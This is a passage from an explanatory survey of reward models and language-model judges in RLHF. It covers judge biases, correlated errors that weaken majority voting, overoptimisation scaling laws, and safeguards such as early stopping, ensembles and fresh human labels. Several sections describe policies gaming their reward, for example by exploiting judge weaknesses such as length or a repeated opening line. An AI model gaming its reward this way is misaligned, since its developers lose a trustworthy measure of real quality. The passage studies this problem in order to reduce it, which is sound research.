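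They measured these priorities on two datasets of choices about safety. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used without further training, set priorities that differed significantly from those of the human annotators. Reward models trained on the human choices could match people's priorities closely, but reinforcement learning didn't reliably pass them on to the chatbot. The annotators weren't an ideal standard either, because they often made choices that went against the principles for no clear reason.

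The study shows what these models prioritise, but not which groups of people share their priorities. How well a model represents people also depends on the subject. In the GATE experiments, for example, GPT-4 could stand in for people on questions about articles, but not on questions about stealing bread.

### Length, position and familiar answers

Judge models and reward models often favour long answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether people's written comments help reduce this bias. It compared a policy whose reward model had learned from such comments with one whose reward model had learned only from which answer was better. Language models judged the first policy better by an average margin of 12.9%. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for length can't explain the result.

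Style can also outweigh content in a reward model's scores. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers where the style favours either the right answer or the wrong one. A 70-billion-parameter model picked the right answer 92% of the time when the style favoured it, but only 54% when the style favoured the wrong one. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model scored 97% and 87%, so better training data can remove much of this bias.

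A judge may also favour whichever answer comes first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, had judges compare each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. They also tried to train some judges to be consistent by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was right in both orders. This had almost no effect because the training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0 and 2 become −1 and +1, just as rewards of 0 and 1 do.

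Judges can favour models from their own company too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one language model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking others. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. When a judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Apparent favouritism can therefore come from shared mistakes, which hiding the name of the model that wrote the answer won't fix.

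### Machine labels compared with human labels

Despite these biases, machine labels sometimes work nearly as well as human ones. *RLTHF* (2025) compared policies trained on each kind of label using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table shows the policies' win rates.

| Source of the labels | Summarising Reddit posts | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
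|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 49.2% |
| People | 60.2% | 55.7% |

GPT-4o's labels were almost as good as people's for summaries but clearly worse for dialogue. The paper's method, which used human labels for only a selected 6% to 7% of the data, beat both GPT-4o's labels and full human labelling. Its advantage over full human labelling probably came from removing some of the noise in the human labels.

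Machine labels are also easy to collect during training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method in which AI feedback on the policy's current answers led to better results than AI feedback collected in advance or traditional RLHF. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on the starting policy's answers may not suit the policy's later ones. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) gives this reason for a similar method. Labels on current answers from a somewhat biased judge may therefore be more useful than better labels on old answers.

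The largest success for machine labelling here also depended on people. Liu and colleagues trained their reward models on 26 million pairs. Language models and earlier reward models had selected or relabelled most of these without human checks, but were guided by examples that people had labelled. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat all other open reward models on seven benchmarks.

In a smaller experiment, adding pairs that language models had filtered on their own raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding human-filtered pairs raised it by 2.3. In a further test, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and language models. Quick human labels may therefore be little better than machine labels.

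### Why more labels may not help

A common remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several and take a majority vote. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

A judge model that is right 80% of the time starts out better than any of them. But if it repeats its mistakes whenever it sees the same pair, asking it five times leaves its accuracy at 80%. Raychev and colleagues found only modest gains from a majority vote over 5 or 16 verdicts from the same judge.

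The 84% figure holds only if annotators err independently, meaning one annotator's mistake on a pair doesn't make another's more likely. But people often make the same mistakes. They may all miss the same false claim or prefer the answer that flatters them, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) lists such flattery among the biases that human preference data introduces. Suppose a fifth of the pairs mislead every annotator, and each annotator is right on 87.5% of the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding annotators can't raise that above 80%.

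Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models. They express the value of n judges as an equivalent number of independent ones,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes how precisely the judges estimate an average, so it doesn't directly predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

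Leading models from different companies still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. The table also includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The middle column is a calculation that assumes equally accurate judges with independent errors.

| Dataset | Average accuracy of one judge | Expected accuracy of a majority of three | Actual accuracy of the majority |
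|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 80% | 68% |

Voting barely helped on the first dataset and made results worse on the second. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, since accurate judges will all seem wrong on a mislabelled pair. Randomly changing up to 10% of the labels had little effect on the correlation among the ten open judges, but wrong labels could matter more for judges that make few errors of their own.

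Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern across 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some options would mislead almost anyone, so not all of this agreement comes from similar training. But more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models came from the same company.

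Systematic errors are worse for a reward model than random ones. If a language model judge picks the better answer 80% of the time and its mistakes are random, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better answer a score advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. This ranking is correct, and more labels make the estimate more precise. If the judge is instead wrong whenever the worse answer is much longer, the reward model learns to favour longer answers, and more labels reinforce that bias.

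### True reward can fall as measured reward rises

Overoptimisation turns such errors into worse behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully how it develops. Collecting enough human labels would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, optimised answers against these smaller models and measured how the gold reward changed.

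The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the policy from its starting point, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the new policy is to give it than the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of these values over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the policies are the same, and for best-of-n sampling it equals

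KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, true reward followed the formula

true reward = d(a − bd)

where a sets the initial gain and b sets how quickly errors in the reward model cancel it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It then falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10, where the policy is no better than at the start. (These values are only for illustration. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, while Gao and colleagues used at most 60,000, for a d of about 3.2.)

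Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality mostly comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Among ordinary answers, for example, longer ones may be better, but a reward model that has learned this will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the reward model doesn't explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width, answers that score 4 points above average are really 2 points better on average. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore still improve quality, though by less than the difference in scores.

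For reinforcement learning, the formula becomes d(a − b log d), with different values of a and b. Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold reward. The gold reward is a model's score, so the experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

### What newer work adds

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4 and found that the reinforcement learning formula also describes methods such as DPO. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality, so length isn't the only feature that policies exploit.

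Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

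Aouad and colleagues' experiments fit this slow growth well. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) and log M fit about equally well, and both fit much better than √M. The trend also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. They didn't test shared errors like those of a judge model. They also used a large reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

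Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. Raychev and colleagues' results for creative writing suggest that policy size can matter. With one type of judge, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The larger policy may have exploited the judge's weaknesses sooner, but it may also have moved further from its starting point with each step.

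### Accuracy on held-out choices

Developers usually test a reward model on choices held out of its training data. Raychev and colleagues' main experiment shows why high accuracy on this test isn't enough. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Reddit votes for stories and used it as the gold evaluator. They then trained smaller judges on pairs of stories it had labelled. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

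The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on held-out pairs at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold evaluator. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67%. A reasoning judge from step 250 of its training also trained a better policy than the version from step 300, although it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%).

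This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two types of judge were trained in different ways, and the gold evaluator was itself a verdict-only model, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. Another language model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the verdict-only side in 42, a margin too small to show which side was better. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line, so a high rating from the gold evaluator doesn't guarantee good writing.

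As with rubric judges, training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates, and a held-out test may contain hardly any of them. Suppose one answer in a thousand uses a trick that earns it a higher score than any answer without the trick. This will hardly affect accuracy on a test set, but best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a 63% chance of selecting an answer that uses the trick.

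If the same judge labelled both the training and test data, a reward model that copies all the judge's labels scores 100%, because the judge's mistakes count as correct answers. Human test labels help with this problem, but the old answers in the test set may still differ from new ones.

High benchmark scores have the same limitation. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve scores on newer benchmarks. Held-out tests can still identify a bad reward model, because one that fails on ordinary answers is unlikely to do well on unusual ones.

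### Weighing the safeguards

Early stopping limits the damage. One of Raychev and colleagues' policies, trained with a reasoning judge, peaked at 803 Elo points but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 scored by a policy trained with a judge that had received no special training. As with rubric rewards, the developer needs an independent measure to know when to stop.

A common alternative is to penalise KL divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at a given distance from that policy. Holding the policy too close to its starting point can also make results worse. When Raychev and colleagues varied how strongly DPO did this, the weakest setting gave the best result.

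Disagreement between reward models can reveal answers that deserve less trust. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 3 and 2, and another answer scores of 5, 5 and 4. Both average 4.7, but a cautious system that compares the lowest scores, 2 and 4, would pick the second answer. But if all three models have learned the same mistake, they may all give the first answer a 9, and the system will accept it. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation, including a paper whose title includes the caveat that they "do not eliminate reward hacking".

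**Using different models to write and judge** should reduce the advantage that Kim and colleagues found for models from the judge's own company. It may do little about other shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent and improved voting on the safety dataset, but on RewardBench the three leading judges did slightly better on their own.

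Even using a different type of judge may not avoid the language model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the two made many of the same mistakes. Possible causes include similar training, reading criteria too literally and disagreement among the human raters, but the data aren't enough to tell which of these are responsible.

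**Fresh human labels on the new policy's answers** address the problem most directly, because they can reveal a mistake that all the models share. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer retrained the reward model k times at equal distances along the way. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, true reward would rise by

b × d × log k

so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good for its policy as the first one was.

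People can't label everything, so a developer has to choose what they label. Christiano and colleagues picked pairs on which several reward models disagreed. This method finds uncertain cases but misses those where every model is confidently wrong, so people should also label some randomly chosen answers.

The random sample also has to be large enough. Raychev and colleagues' check used 80 comparisons and gave a win rate of 52.5%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 400 comparisons. The annotators should have the guidelines and search tools that helped in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because someone who can't check a false claim may accept it, as the judge model did.
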